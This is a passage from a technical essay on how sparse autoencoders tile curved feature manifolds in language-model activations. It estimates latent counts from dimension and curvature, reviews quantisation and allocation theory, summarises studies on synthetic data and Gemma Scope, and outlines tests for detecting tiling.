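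On a circle, the first step of matching pursuit selects the nearest atom at any strength, as TopK does with $k=1$. The remainder is at right angles to that atom, so the second step selects the atom closest to that direction rather than a neighbour of the first. If the number of atoms is a multiple of four, two steps rebuild the point exactly, so a finer tiling does not improve reconstruction. With one step, a finer tiling helps as much as it does under TopK. Matching pursuit also limits the number of active latents instead of applying an L1 penalty. A matching pursuit SAE therefore differs from an L1 SAE in both objective and encoder, and comparing the two would not separate their effects.

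Results on language models do not fill the gap, because the benchmarks average over thousands of features and do not record how many latents a particular manifold receives or how the loss on that manifold changes with width. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) summarises the results as better reconstruction, with no improvement in sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can predict a known concept, or in absorption, where a specific latent takes over some cases that a more general one should cover. The method also needs a separate encoder pass for each active latent, run in sequence.

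## Estimating how many latents a curve needs from its dimension and curvature

When an encoder can tile a feature, the feature's shape determines how many latents the tiling needs and how much it saves over a dense code. A circle suits a dense code unusually well because it fits in two dimensions. Other curves wind through many dimensions, and some features are surfaces.

### Dimension of the curve, dimension of its subspace

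A dense code has up to $K$ active latents at each point, because it gives the point's coordinates in the whole subspace. A local code uses only atoms near the point. One atom is enough for a rough reconstruction. With $d+1$ atoms, the code can also follow the manifold near the point, since one atom supplies the direction of the point itself and the other $d$ supply the directions along the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues draw a similar contrast between tilings, where the intrinsic dimension matters, and compact groups, where the embedding dimension matters.

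On a centred circle, $K$ and $d+1$ both equal 2, so a code that uses two neighbouring atoms has as many active latents as the dense code. $K$ also equals $d+1$ for a hollow sphere in any number of dimensions. For these shapes, a tiling has fewer active latents than the dense code only if it uses fewer than $d+1$ at a point and accepts some error.

The advantage of tiling is much larger for a curve that bends through many dimensions. Take

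$$x(\theta)=\tfrac12\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta,\ \cos3\theta,\ \sin3\theta,\ \cos4\theta,\ \sin4\theta),$$

which resembles the number helix without its straight line. Every point is at distance 1 from the origin. The curve has $d=1$ and $K=8$, so the dense code has eight active latents at a typical point. With 50 evenly spaced atoms, a single active latent leaves an average squared error of 0.0098. Under an L0 penalty the dense code then costs $8\lambda$ and the tiling $\lambda+0.0098$, which is less whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.0014. A centred circle with 18 atoms has almost the same error, but the tiling saves only one active latent, so $\lambda$ has to be above 0.010.

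The L1 penalty shows the same difference. The dense code's average activation sum is 2.55 times the minimum on the four-frequency curve and 1.27 times the minimum on the circle. These figures, and the others in this section without a named source, are direct calculations with the best possible latents, not results from trained SAEs.

Curves like this seem to occur in language models, such as the number helix and the curve on which a model tracks the number of characters in a line. A latent with zero bias always fires on half of a centred circle, but it can fire on just a fifth of the four-frequency curve, and it fires on the same arc at every strength. With many such latents, the activation sum is 1.40 times the strength, compared with 2.55 for the dense code. An L1 penalty therefore favours localised latents on this curve even when strength varies, and a ReLU encoder can produce them, although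 training might still find a different solution.

### One active latent per region

An activation can take any positive value, so an atom fits every point along its direction equally well. The error therefore depends only on the points' directions, measured from the origin or from the SAE's bias if it has one. To compare shapes, we can scale every point to length 1, which turns a curve into a path of some length $\Lambda$ on the unit sphere.

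A point at a small angle $\delta$ from its atom loses a share $\sin^2\delta\approx\delta^2$ of its squared length. With $n$ evenly spaced atoms, each atom serves a stretch of length $\Lambda/n$, and the average error is

$$\frac{1}{12}\left(\frac{\Lambda}{n}\right)^2 .$$

For the centred circle, $\Lambda=2\pi$, so the error is $\pi^2/(3n^2)$. About 18 atoms reduce it to 1%. The four-frequency curve has $\Lambda=17.2$, so it needs 50 atoms for the same error. The embedding dimension does not appear in the formula, although a curve that uses more dimensions is often longer.

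On a surface, $n$ atoms divide the area into $n$ patches. The width of a patch shrinks only as the square root of $n$, so the squared error falls as $1/n$. For an ordinary sphere it is about $2/n$, and 1% error takes about 200 atoms. In general a region's width shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, so

$$\text{error}\ \propto\ n^{-2/d}.$$

Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes 10 times as many atoms on a curve and 100 times as many on a surface. A hollow sphere needs about 2,200 atoms for 1% error when $d=3$ and about 2.7 million when $d=6$. This fits Michaud and colleagues' results on higher-dimensional spheres, where the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

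Replacing each point by the nearest of a limited number of stored points is an old problem in signal transmission, known as quantisation. Canas, Poggio and Rosasco (2012), in *Learning Manifolds with K-Means and K-Flats*, apply its results to k-means, the clustering method that chooses $k$ centres so as to minimise the average squared distance from each data point to its nearest centre. From the work of Zador (1982) and of Graf and Luschgy (2000), they take the result that the error of the best $k$ centres approaches

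$$C\left(\int p(x)^{d/(d+2)}\,dx\right)^{(d+2)/d} k^{-2/d},$$

where $p$ is the density of the data and $C$ depends only on $d$. They cite Gruber for the extension to manifolds. For a curve, $C$ is 1/12, and if the points are evenly spread the formula reduces to the one above. The performance they derive depends on the intrinsic dimension and not on the embedding dimension, which may even be infinite.

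A k-means centre is a fixed point, so a feature of varying strength would need centres at several distances from the origin, and strength would count as another dimension. A latent can scale its atom, so one atom covers all strengths, provided that the encoder can turn the latent on for inputs in the right directions.

These rates describe the best dictionary given unlimited data. Canas and colleagues also bound the error that comes from a finite sample, and that part of their bound grows with the number of centres. In their simulations on a 19-dimensional sphere with small training sets, the error on new points first fell and then rose as they added centres. SAEs train on billions of activations, so common features have plenty of data, but rare ones may not. If a curved feature occurs once in 10 million activation vectors, a training set of 8 billion contains only 800 examples of it.

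### Two or more neighbouring atoms

Two atoms can reproduce any point in the wedge between them. On the unit sphere, this wedge appears as an arc of a great circle, the kind of circle whose plane passes through the sphere's centre. A local code with two active latents therefore makes an error only where the path of directions bends away from a great circle. Let $\kappa$ be the rate of this bending, which mathematicians call geodesic curvature. Between two atoms a distance $h$ apart, the path strays from the arc by up to $\kappa h^2/8$. Squaring this departure and averaging it over the gap gives

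$$\frac{\kappa^2h^4}{120}=\frac{\kappa^2}{120}\left(\frac{\Lambda}{n}\right)^4 .$$

In $d$ dimensions, $d+1$ neighbouring atoms span the point and the directions along the manifold, and what they miss is again the bend. The departure grows as the square of the region's width, so

$$\text{error}\ \propto\ \kappa^2\,n^{-4/d}.$$

A shape can be curved in the ordinary sense and still have $\kappa=0$. A centred circle is the simplest example, since its path of directions is a great circle, and a flat spiral around the origin is another. A straight segment that misses the origin has no curvature of any kind, but the directions of its points still sweep through an angle. It therefore needs several atoms with one active latent, just like an arc of the circle, but only the atoms at its ends with two.

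A circle lifted away from the origin does bend. In the cone from the previous section with $h=1$, a circle of radius 1 lies at height 1 above the origin, so the direction of every point is tilted 45 degrees out of the parallel plane through the origin. Scaled to length 1, the points form a circle of radius 0.71, so $\Lambda=4.44$, and $\kappa=1$. With 16 atoms, the spacing is 0.278. The average error is $0.278^2/12=0.0064$ of the squared length with one active latent and $0.278^4/120=0.00005$ with two. Doubling the number of atoms divides the first error by 4 and the second by 16.

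| Shape | $d$ | $K$ | Active latents in the dense code | Atoms for 1% error, one active latent | Atoms for 0.1% error, $d+1$ active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred circle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 3, with no error |
| Circle tilted 45 degrees | 1 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| Ordinary sphere | 2 | 3 | 3 | 200 | 4, with no error |
| Four-frequency curve | 1 | 8 | 8 | 50 | 26 |

The figure of 0.00005 assumes that the atoms point at places on the circle. Tilting them slightly outwards, so that each arc between neighbours crosses the path instead of lying entirely inside it, reduces the error to about a sixth of that. If the atoms stay on the curve, a third neighbour would not help much. Latents cannot be negative, so any mixture of nearby atoms falls on the inner side of the bend, and the best mixture is already on the line between the two closest.

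The tilted circle also has a dense code with only three latents. Their atoms point at the corners of a triangle drawn around the circle, so all three latents are non-negative at every point. The reconstruction is exact, and a linear encoder can compute the code at any strength, but all three latents are active at nearly every point. A tiling with 16 atoms has an error of 0.00005 with two active latents and 0.0064 with one. At the values of $\lambda$ used in the earlier L0 tables, 0.01 and 0.1, one active latent gives the lowest loss. The fast rate $n^{-4/d}$ therefore matters mainly when the penalty per active latent is small, or when a TopK budget allows $d+1$ active latents.

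With two latents active, the reconstruction error falls as $h^4$. Under an L1 penalty, however, the excess in the activation sum averages $h^2/12$ regardless of curvature. This excess is larger than the reconstruction error, so the loss follows the slower $h^2$ rate.

Canas and colleagues also analyse k-flats, which approximates a manifold with flat $d$-dimensional pieces. Their bounds imply that the error falls as $k^{-4/d}$ and increases with the total curvature. The flats are separate, whereas neighbouring regions of a tiling share atoms. On a closed loop, $n$ atoms form only $n/2$ separate pairs but $n$ overlapping ones. Sharing atoms therefore halves the length of curve each pair covers and, with the best placement of atoms in both cases, reduces the error by a factor of 16.

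### Where the atoms should crowd

If points are more common on one part of a curve, or if one part bends more sharply, even spacing is not optimal. Let $p$ be the density of points at a given place on the curve and $\rho$ the number of atoms per unit of length there, so that the gap between atoms is $1/\rho$. With one active latent, that place contributes $p/(12\rho^2)$ to the error. At the best arrangement, moving an atom from one place to another cannot lower the total, so an extra atom must save the same amount everywhere. The saving is proportional to $p/\rho^3$, which gives the same rule as an L1 penalty does on the circle,

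$$\rho\ \propto\ p^{1/3}.$$

With two active latents, the contribution is $p\kappa^2/(120\rho^4)$ and the saving from an extra atom is proportional to $p\kappa^2/\rho^5$. The best density is then

$$\rho\ \propto\ \kappa^{2/5}\,p^{1/5}.$$

With two active latents, a stretch of the path has to be 32 times as common to get twice the density of atoms, compared with eight times as common with one active latent. A stretch that bends six times as sharply also gets about twice the density with two active latents, while the sharpness of the bend has no effect with one. Where the path follows a great circle, the two-latent formula gives a density of zero, because two atoms at the ends of the stretch are enough if they are less than 180 degrees apart.

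The cube root is the $d=1$ case of the quantisation formula, whose integrand is $p^{d/(d+2)}$. The exponent is 1/2 on surfaces and approaches 1 as the dimension rises, so the density of atoms follows the data density more closely on higher-dimensional features. With $d+1$ active latents and equal bending in all directions, the density of atoms is proportional to $\kappa^{2d/(d+4)}p^{d/(d+4)}$.

The feature's strength also affects the spacing, because the squared error grows with the square of that strength. A part of the curve where the feature is usually twice as strong should count as four times as common, so in the one-latent code it gets about 1.6 times the density of atoms.

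### Local coordinate coding

Yu, Zhang and Gong developed a theory of local codes well before SAEs, in *Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding* (2009). They wanted to learn complicated functions of data on a manifold with a linear model. Their method chooses a set of anchor points and rebuilds each data point as a weighted sum of nearby anchors, with weights that add up to 1. A linear function of the weights can then approximate any smooth function on the manifold.

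Their main theorem limits the number of anchors needed. If $N$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover a manifold with well-defined curvature, then at most $(1+d)N$ anchors are enough for an approximation error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Since $N$ grows as $\varepsilon^{-d}$, this error falls as the number of anchors to the power $-2/d$. The error is a distance, so squaring it gives the rate of $n^{-4/d}$ derived above for squared error. The number of anchors depends on $d$ and not on the dimension of the surrounding space.

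Yu and colleagues stress that a local code has to be sparse but a sparse code need not be local. They compared two coding methods on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. One used an L1 penalty. The other multiplied each weight in the penalty by the squared distance from the anchor to the point, so that distant anchors were penalized more. Each method learned 128 anchors from 50,000 points, and a linear model then learned a function on the roll from 500 labelled points. The root mean squared error was 4.66 with the L1 penalty and 0.20 with the distance penalty. When they fixed the anchors at random points on the roll, the L1 method gave nonzero weights to anchors far from the point it was reconstructing.

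The number of active latents suggests why the L1 method did so little to favour local codes. A Swiss roll has $d=2$ and $K=3$, so a local code with $d+1$ anchors uses three, and so does a code that uses the same three directions everywhere. Several layers of the roll also lie in the same direction from its centre, and a code that can rescale its anchors can use the same ones for all of those layers. Unlike an SAE, the sparse coding in this experiment allowed negative weights and solved for the best weights at each point. Yu and colleagues noticed that the weights in the local code tended to be non-negative without any rule requiring it. An SAE does require non-negative weights, which pushes it towards local codes even though its penalty does not depend on distance.

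### Why measured losses fall more slowly than the formulas

The formulas describe the part of the loss that more atoms can remove. A measured loss also includes a part that they cannot remove, and this makes the loss fall more slowly. Suppose that the loss is $R(n)+B$, where $R$ falls as $n^{-\alpha}$ and the floor $B$ is constant. A plot of the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the width then has the slope

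$$-\alpha\,\frac{R}{R+B},$$

so a loss that is five-sixths floor falls at only one-sixth of the underlying rate.

Michaud and colleagues found that the loss of their ReLU SAEs on hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8 fell roughly as $n^{-0.05}$ as the number of latents $n$ grew from 100 to 10,000. If the L1 excess fell as $n^{-2/d}$, the exponent for these spheres would be between $-0.4$ and $-0.25$, whether $d$ is the dimension of the surface or of the space around it.

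The floor can account for the difference. At $\lambda=0.1$, no dictionary can bring the loss for a unit vector below 0.0975. If the rest of the loss falls as $n^{-0.3}$, an average slope of 0.05 over the measured range requires the activation sum to be about 37% above its minimum at 100 latents and 9% above it at 10,000. The total loss would then fall from 0.134 to 0.107. These excesses seem plausible, since a dense code of 14 latents on a sphere in seven dimensions is 119% above the minimum. They are estimates inferred from the slope, not measurements, and the limits of the ReLU encoder may also flatten the curve.

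The value of 0.05 therefore depends on more than the sphere. A heavier or lighter part of the curve would give a different value, and the slope should keep shrinking as the loss approaches its floor.

### Dimension and curvature in synthetic data

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) varied dimension and curvature separately across 150 manifolds that they built in a 128-dimensional space. Each manifold starts as a flat $d$-dimensional cube, with $d$ between 4 and 16, to which they added 256 cosine waves in random directions. They drew the waves' amplitude, which determines how strongly the cube bends, from 0.3 to 5 independently of $d$, and left 13 manifolds flat as controls.

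For each manifold they trained TopK SAEs with $k=32$ at five widths between 256 and 4,096, using new points at every step and the same stopping rule at every width. They recorded the slope of error against width on logarithmic axes and the error at the largest width. They then measured how well dimension and amplitude predict each quantity, using $R^2$, the share of variation explained.

| Quantity | Dimension alone | Curvature amplitude alone | Both |
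|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The SAEs reconstructed the flat controls almost perfectly, with errors below 0.00002 of the squared length. A flat cube with $d\le16$ fits in a small subspace, so a budget of 32 is more than enough for a dense code.

The regressions cover only the 113 curved manifolds with $d\ge7$. Near any point, a manifold can move in $d$ directions. Its bending can add one further direction for each pair of these, including each direction paired with itself, which makes up to $d(d+1)/2$. If

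$$d+\frac{d(d+1)}{2}\le k,$$

the active latents can span the manifold's own directions and all the directions in which it bends. Second-order bending then no longer limits the reconstruction. With $k=32$ this is possible at $d=6$, which needs 27, but not at $d=7$, which needs 35. The condition omits the atom for the point itself, but including it would not move the boundary, since the counts would be 28 and 36. It also ignores signs, so an SAE with non-negative latents may need more.

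The results roughly agree with the formula for $d+1$ active latents. The error should be proportional to $\kappa^2n^{-4/d}$, so on a log-log plot of error against $n$, the slope depends only on dimension, and greater curvature raises the line without changing its slope. Dimension should also affect the error at a fixed width, as it did. The agreement is only rough because the formula assumes a fine tiling, while 4,096 atoms spread over a 16-dimensional manifold amount to fewer than two per dimension. The budget of 32 is also larger than $d+1$, so the active latents can capture some of the curvature.

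The formula predicts larger error on curved manifolds at every finite width, but that error goes to zero as $n$ grows. The larger error measured at 4,096 latents therefore doesn't show that a wider dictionary would still fall short. Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that a curved manifold leaves an irreducible residual even when atoms become dense on it, proportional to curvature times the squared size of a neighbourhood. But the neighbourhoods shrink as the atoms become denser, so the residual shrinks too. In the limit, every point has an atom pointing at it, and one active latent is enough.

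*The Geometric Wall* concludes that extra width reduces the residual only slowly over the widths trained, and it notes that the error at the largest width is not the infinite-width limit. Its conference abstract makes the stronger claim that any sparse linear approximation of a curved manifold must leave an irreducible residual. The experiment supports only the weaker claim, which still matters in practice. At $d=16$ the formula gives an error that falls as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many latents.

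### Dimension and curvature in Gemma

Zaher and colleagues also studied 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. These SAEs cover all 26 layers of the 2B model and all 42 layers of the 9B model. For each layer, they estimated how fast the reconstruction error falls as SAE width grows, with about 50 latents active. They compared these rates with four measurements of the shape of the layer's activations, including intrinsic dimension and curvature. The curvature measure is the share of variance that a flat fit misses among an activation's 200 nearest neighbours, minus the share missed among its 30 nearest neighbours.

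Curvature was the best single predictor of the rate, explaining 98% of the variation between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model, compared with 88% and 81% for intrinsic dimension. Layers with more curvature gained less from extra width. This seems to contradict the synthetic result, in which curvature hardly affected the rate.

Zaher and colleagues reconcile the two with the same floor effect that flattens the loss on hollow spheres. Gemma Scope offers only two widths at most layers, so their fit there assumes no floor, and a higher floor shows up as a slower rate. They could estimate the floor at six layers that have more widths. In the three from the 2B model, the rate fitted without a floor fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose, while the rate fitted with a floor stayed between 0.38 and 0.40. Curvature in these layers therefore seems to slow the first rate by raising the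 floor. Of the three layers from the 9B model, layer 20 had both the lowest rate after allowing for a floor and the highest intrinsic dimension.

Curvature and the rate both change smoothly with depth, so they might be related only through depth. To test this, Zaher and colleagues left out blocks of neighbouring layers, along with the layers next to each block, and predicted the missing rates from the rest. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together reached an $R^2$ of 0.83 in the 2B model and 0.96 in the 9B model, while no function of depth alone exceeded 0.18. But after they removed a smooth depth trend, geometry could not predict the remaining variation in the rates. Depth could not predict the variation left after accounting for geometry either. The experiment on real models therefore cannot completely separate the effects of geometry and depth.

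Incomplete training may also add error. The SAEs with up to about 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, and those with about a million on 16 billion. Zaher and colleagues estimate that the widest would have needed about 60 billion tokens to converge to the same degree. Wide SAEs may therefore have larger errors than their geometry requires, which would also lower the measured rate. Both models belong to one family, and all the SAEs were trained on the residual stream, the running sum of activations passed from one layer to the next.

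This study also measures the geometry of whole activation vectors, not of single features. At the six layers with more widths, the estimated intrinsic dimension is about 15 to 26, presumably because many features add up. A wider neighbourhood may include activations with different features present, and that change could be mistaken for curvature. The Gemma results therefore cannot be used to determine how many latents cover a weekday circle or a number helix. That number also depends on how else the dictionary could use those latents.

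## Estimating how many latents a curve receives when features compete for width

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so each one that helps tile a circle is unavailable for other features. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as the problem of dividing these latents among many features to minimize the total loss. They adapt the mathematics from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024), which models how a neural network should divide its capacity among clusters of data that each require a different function.

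### Splitting the loss by feature

Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is present, and $n_i$ the number of latents that serve it. $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on the feature when it is present. The problem is to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N .$$

The loss splits up this way if each latent fires only when one particular feature is present, its atom lies in that feature's subspace, and the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. Errors on different features are then perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. An L1 or L0 penalty is a sum over latents, and each latent belongs to one feature, so the penalty also splits by feature. TopK is harder to fit into this model because all the features present in an input share the same k active latents.

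Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features are not perpendicular and that absorption breaks the first assumption. The earlier calculations also show that L1 and L0 both favour a single atom for features that often occur together, which is another problem for the model. It is therefore most plausible for features that rarely occur together.

The rule for dividing the latents is simple if each further latent on a feature saves no more than the one before. The next latent should go wherever it lowers the total loss most, which means to the feature with the largest

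$$p_i\,\big[L_i(n_i)-L_i(n_i+1)\big].$$

When every feature is a single direction of fixed strength, only the first latent assigned to a feature lowers the loss. The best SAE of width $N$ therefore gives one latent to each of the $N$ most frequent features. A wider SAE adds rarer features in order of frequency.

### A circle against a rarer feature

Suppose $\lambda=0.1$ and a circle of radius 1 is 1,000 times as frequent as the most common one-direction feature that still has no latent. A latent for that feature would lower the loss by about 0.9 per occurrence of the feature. The circle should therefore keep gaining latents until the next one lowers the loss by less than 0.0009 per occurrence of the circle.

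Under L1, adding one more atom to a circle with $n$ atoms lowers the loss by about $2\pi^2\lambda/(3n^3)$. Setting this equal to 0.0009 gives $n^3\approx730$, or 9 atoms. The exact losses also give 9, since the ninth atom lowers the loss by 0.0011 and the tenth by 0.0008. Under L0, the reduction on a full circle is $2\pi^2/(3n^3)$, without the factor $\lambda$, which gives $n^3\approx7{,}300$, or 19 atoms. These counts, and the others in this section without a named source, are direct calculations with the best possible latents.

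A circle has to be eight times as common to receive twice as many atoms. Even one that is a million times as frequent as the next undiscovered feature gets only about 90 atoms under L1 and 190 under L0.

With L0, the best number of atoms for the circle also jumps, from the three it needs for exact reconstruction to about ten, once the circle is more than about 130 times as frequent as the competing feature. The jump, which L1 does not have, occurs because each new atom saves the same 0.0068 until the circle is full.

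### How the share depends on dimension

Now suppose that the part of a feature's loss that extra latents can remove falls as $n^{-\beta}$. One more latent saves an amount proportional to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. At the best allocation this saving is the same for every feature that has latents, so

$$n_i\ \propto\ p_i^{\,1/(1+\beta)} .$$

For the circle, $\beta=2$ and the share of latents grows as the cube root of frequency. On a manifold of higher intrinsic dimension $d$, the loss falls more slowly as latents are added, with $\beta=2/d$ when one latent is active at a time, so the share rises more steeply with frequency. The table shows this for hollow spheres under L0 at $\lambda=0.1$, each a million times as frequent as the competing feature.

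| Feature | $d$ | $\beta$ | Exponent on frequency, $1/(1+\beta)$ | Atoms received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 190 |
| Ordinary sphere | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1,500 |
| Hollow sphere | 3 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 4,600 |
| Hollow sphere | 6 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 19,000 |

At a frequency ratio of 1,000, the ordinary sphere receives 47 latents and the circle receives 19. A few common curves would take up little of a dictionary with a million latents, but a few dozen common six-dimensional spheres could take up more than half of it. These figures assume features of fixed strength. If strength varies and the SAE's loss levels off at about two latents per embedding dimension, as it did in the experiments on thick shells, a feature stops gaining latents at that point.

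### Does training divide latents this way?

Brill tested the allocation formula with nearest-neighbour regression on simulated clusters. At a total capacity of 500 units, Brill tried 2,000 random combinations of the allocation exponent and the rank at which allocation stops, and the best combination appeared consistent with the predicted values. This confirms that the formula describes a good allocation, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find one, because Brill imposed each allocation instead of letting training determine it.

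In the closest test on SAEs, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025, *Position*) trained TopK SAEs with 80 latents on synthetic data with 800 features in ten clusters. For each input, they sampled one cluster, with a probability that fell as a power law, and then eight features from it. After training, they matched every latent to a true feature and counted the latents in each cluster. The count grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4.

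That is steeper than the allocation model permits for manifolds, where the exponent $1/(1+\beta)$ is always below 1. But the clusters are sets of separate directions, so the model's discrete-feature version is a better comparison. It would give all 80 latents to the most frequent cluster, which has 80 features, whereas the fitted power law gives that cluster about 38. Training favoured frequent features, as the model predicts, but much less strictly. The discrepancy may come from the data as much as from training, since the true directions are random and not perpendicular, and one atom can partly represent features from several clusters.

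Training may also miss the best allocation. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports results from 200 SAEs trained on data designed to study absorption, where one feature never occurs without another. Theory predicts when the optimal dictionary merges such a pair. None of the SAEs merged the features or recovered the full dictionary, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. A correct argument about the lowest possible loss can therefore fail to describe SAEs like these.

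### When common manifolds take most of the dictionary

What happens as dictionaries grow depends on how many rarer features are waiting for latents. Sort the features by frequency and suppose that the frequency of the $i$-th falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If all features also share the same $\beta$, the allocation rule gives

$$n_i\ \propto\ i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)} .$$

If $\beta>\alpha$, this falls slowly enough that the many rarer features together receive most of any additional width. The number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

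If $\beta<\alpha$, the sum of the shares converges, so a small set of very common features takes up a fixed fraction of the dictionary at any width. The number of features found then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$. Michaud and colleagues call this the pathological regime. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, doubling the width increases the number of features found by only about 62%.

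A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which the most frequent feature was a manifold with a loss of $n^{-\beta}$ and every other feature was discrete, with $\alpha=0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

Solving the simulation's equations directly gives close to 3 million features for any $\beta$ between about 0.03 and 0.08. The number rises to 7 million at $\beta=0.2$ and 61 million at $\beta=0.5$, the boundary between the regimes. With the circle's $\beta=2$, the manifold takes up only about 13,000 latents, and almost all of the remaining 100 million represent features.

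The simulation also assumes unlimited data. With $\alpha=0.5$, the feature ranked 3 million is about 5 billion times rarer than the manifold. Even if the manifold were present in every activation vector, that feature would occur only about three times in the 16 billion tokens used to train the widest Gemma Scope SAEs. Features ranked beyond about 6 million would be expected to occur less than once. A real SAE would therefore never have had the chance to learn most of the features that the simulated SAE misses.

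### How fast feature frequencies fall

No one can observe the frequencies of a language model's true features, so Michaud and colleagues looked at how often the latents of trained SAEs fire. They sorted the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs by firing rate and fitted a power law between ranks 100 and 10,000. The slope was $-0.74$ for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and $-0.57$ for one with about 32,000. They suggest from these slopes that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7, if each latent corresponds to one feature.

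That reading does not match their definition. A frequency that falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ has a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$, so slopes of $-0.57$ and $-0.74$ imply an $\alpha$ of about $-0.43$ and $-0.26$. A negative $\alpha$ would rule out the pathological regime, since $\beta$ is positive. But it may hold for only part of the range, because the rarest latents could follow a steeper law.

Other SAEs do show a steeper tail. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured firing rates in three TopK SAEs and found exponents between $-1.00$ and $-1.20$ in the middle of the range, with a sharper drop among the least active latents. In the model's terms, $\alpha$ is between 0 and 0.2 in the middle and higher in the tail. Some form of power law seems to describe the middle reasonably well. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*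 (2024) fitted a Zipf curve, a power law with a small offset in rank, to latent firing rates with an $R^2$ of 0.98. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, uses a power law as its default for feature frequencies.

These are all latent frequencies, and tiling changes them. A circle present on 10% of inputs and covered by 20 latents, with one active at a time, appears in such a plot as 20 latents that each fire on 0.5% of inputs. Absorption also distorts the plot, as do latents for combinations of features. The two Gemma Scope slopes already suggest such a problem. If each latent were one feature, a wider SAE would extend the curve to rarer features without changing the slope at the same ranks.

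Michaud and colleagues also estimate $\alpha$ from the scaling laws of language models, though they call this estimate highly speculative. If a network's features are the units of skill that it learns in order of usefulness, its loss should fall with size at a rate set by $\alpha$. Published exponents for the number of parameters are 0.07 and 0.34, which differ by a factor of about five.

These exponents also depend on how capacity grows with the number of parameters. Brill considers the possibility that capacity grows with the width of the network's layers. In one well-known family of models, width grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.387, so an exponent of 0.34 would correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 0.9. Brill's theory, which treats the data as randomly connected clusters, predicts an $\alpha$ of 1 for high-dimensional data. If common manifolds use up the capacity of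 language models, however, the models' scaling exponent reflects $\beta$ and carries no information about $\alpha$.

### How fast the loss on a manifold falls

The estimates of $\beta$ are no more certain. The slope of about 0.05 that Michaud and colleagues measured on hollow spheres would put an SAE in the pathological regime for most of the positive values of $\alpha$ above. But a floor in the loss flattens that slope, and the floor doesn't affect where the next latent should go. $\beta$ should therefore describe only the loss that more latents can remove, which gives $1/3$ at $d=6$. With $\alpha=0.2$, an SAE would be in the pathological regime at $\beta=0.05$ and well outside it at $\beta=1/3$.

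The measured scaling of whole SAEs does not resolve this either. In the model, the loss falls with width at a rate equal to the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Zaher and colleagues cite an exponent of 0.181 for SAEs on a layer of GPT-4, and the Gemma exponents at the same relative depth are within about 0.03 of it. A value near 0.18 could mean that features are running out slowly or that common manifolds are absorbing latents, and a floor on the loss would lower the measured exponent in both cases. The measured exponent also describes reconstruction error at a fixed number of active latents, whereas the model's loss includes the sparsity penalty.

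Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in the pathological regime, because they know neither the true distribution of feature frequencies nor the geometry of the manifolds in real networks. They present the work as a way to frame the problem.

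## Testing a trained dictionary for tiling

A trained dictionary doesn't show which curve each latent helps represent, so to test it for tiling, researchers need a manifold on which they already know the position of every point. Bhalla and colleagues used sets of prompts, each varying one quantity, such as 150 sentences that each state a temperature and 199 that each state a year. They ran the prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded the activation at the last token, and plotted the main components to see the curve. They could then pass the same activations through an SAE and see how its latents divide the curve.

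Four properties help distinguish a dense code from a tiling: how many latents represent the curve, where each one fires, how similar their atoms are, and which of them fire together. The table gives directly calculated values of these properties for three codes that all reconstruct the unit circle exactly, so reconstruction error cannot distinguish them. The dense code uses four latents, the tiling is the two-neighbour code with 16 atoms, and the diluted code is the redundant 24-atom code from the TopK calculations.

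| | Dense code | Tiling | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents on the circle | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| Latents needed to explain 90% of the variance | 4 | 14 | 17 |
| Share of the circle on which each latent fires | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Cosine between neighbouring atoms | 0 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Other latents that ever fire with a given latent | 2 of 3 | 2 of 15 | 22 of 23 |

Telling the three codes apart takes more than one check. The number of latents needed distinguishes the dense code from the other two but hardly separates tiling from dilution. The share of the circle on which each latent fires distinguishes tiling but is the same for the dense and diluted codes.

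### How many latents the manifold needs

The synthetic benchmark's capture score, the share of a manifold's variance that a few selected latents explain, also works on a real model. If the code is dense, the score should reach its maximum at between $K$ and $2K$ latents. If the code is tiled or diluted, the score should keep rising well past $2K$ latents.

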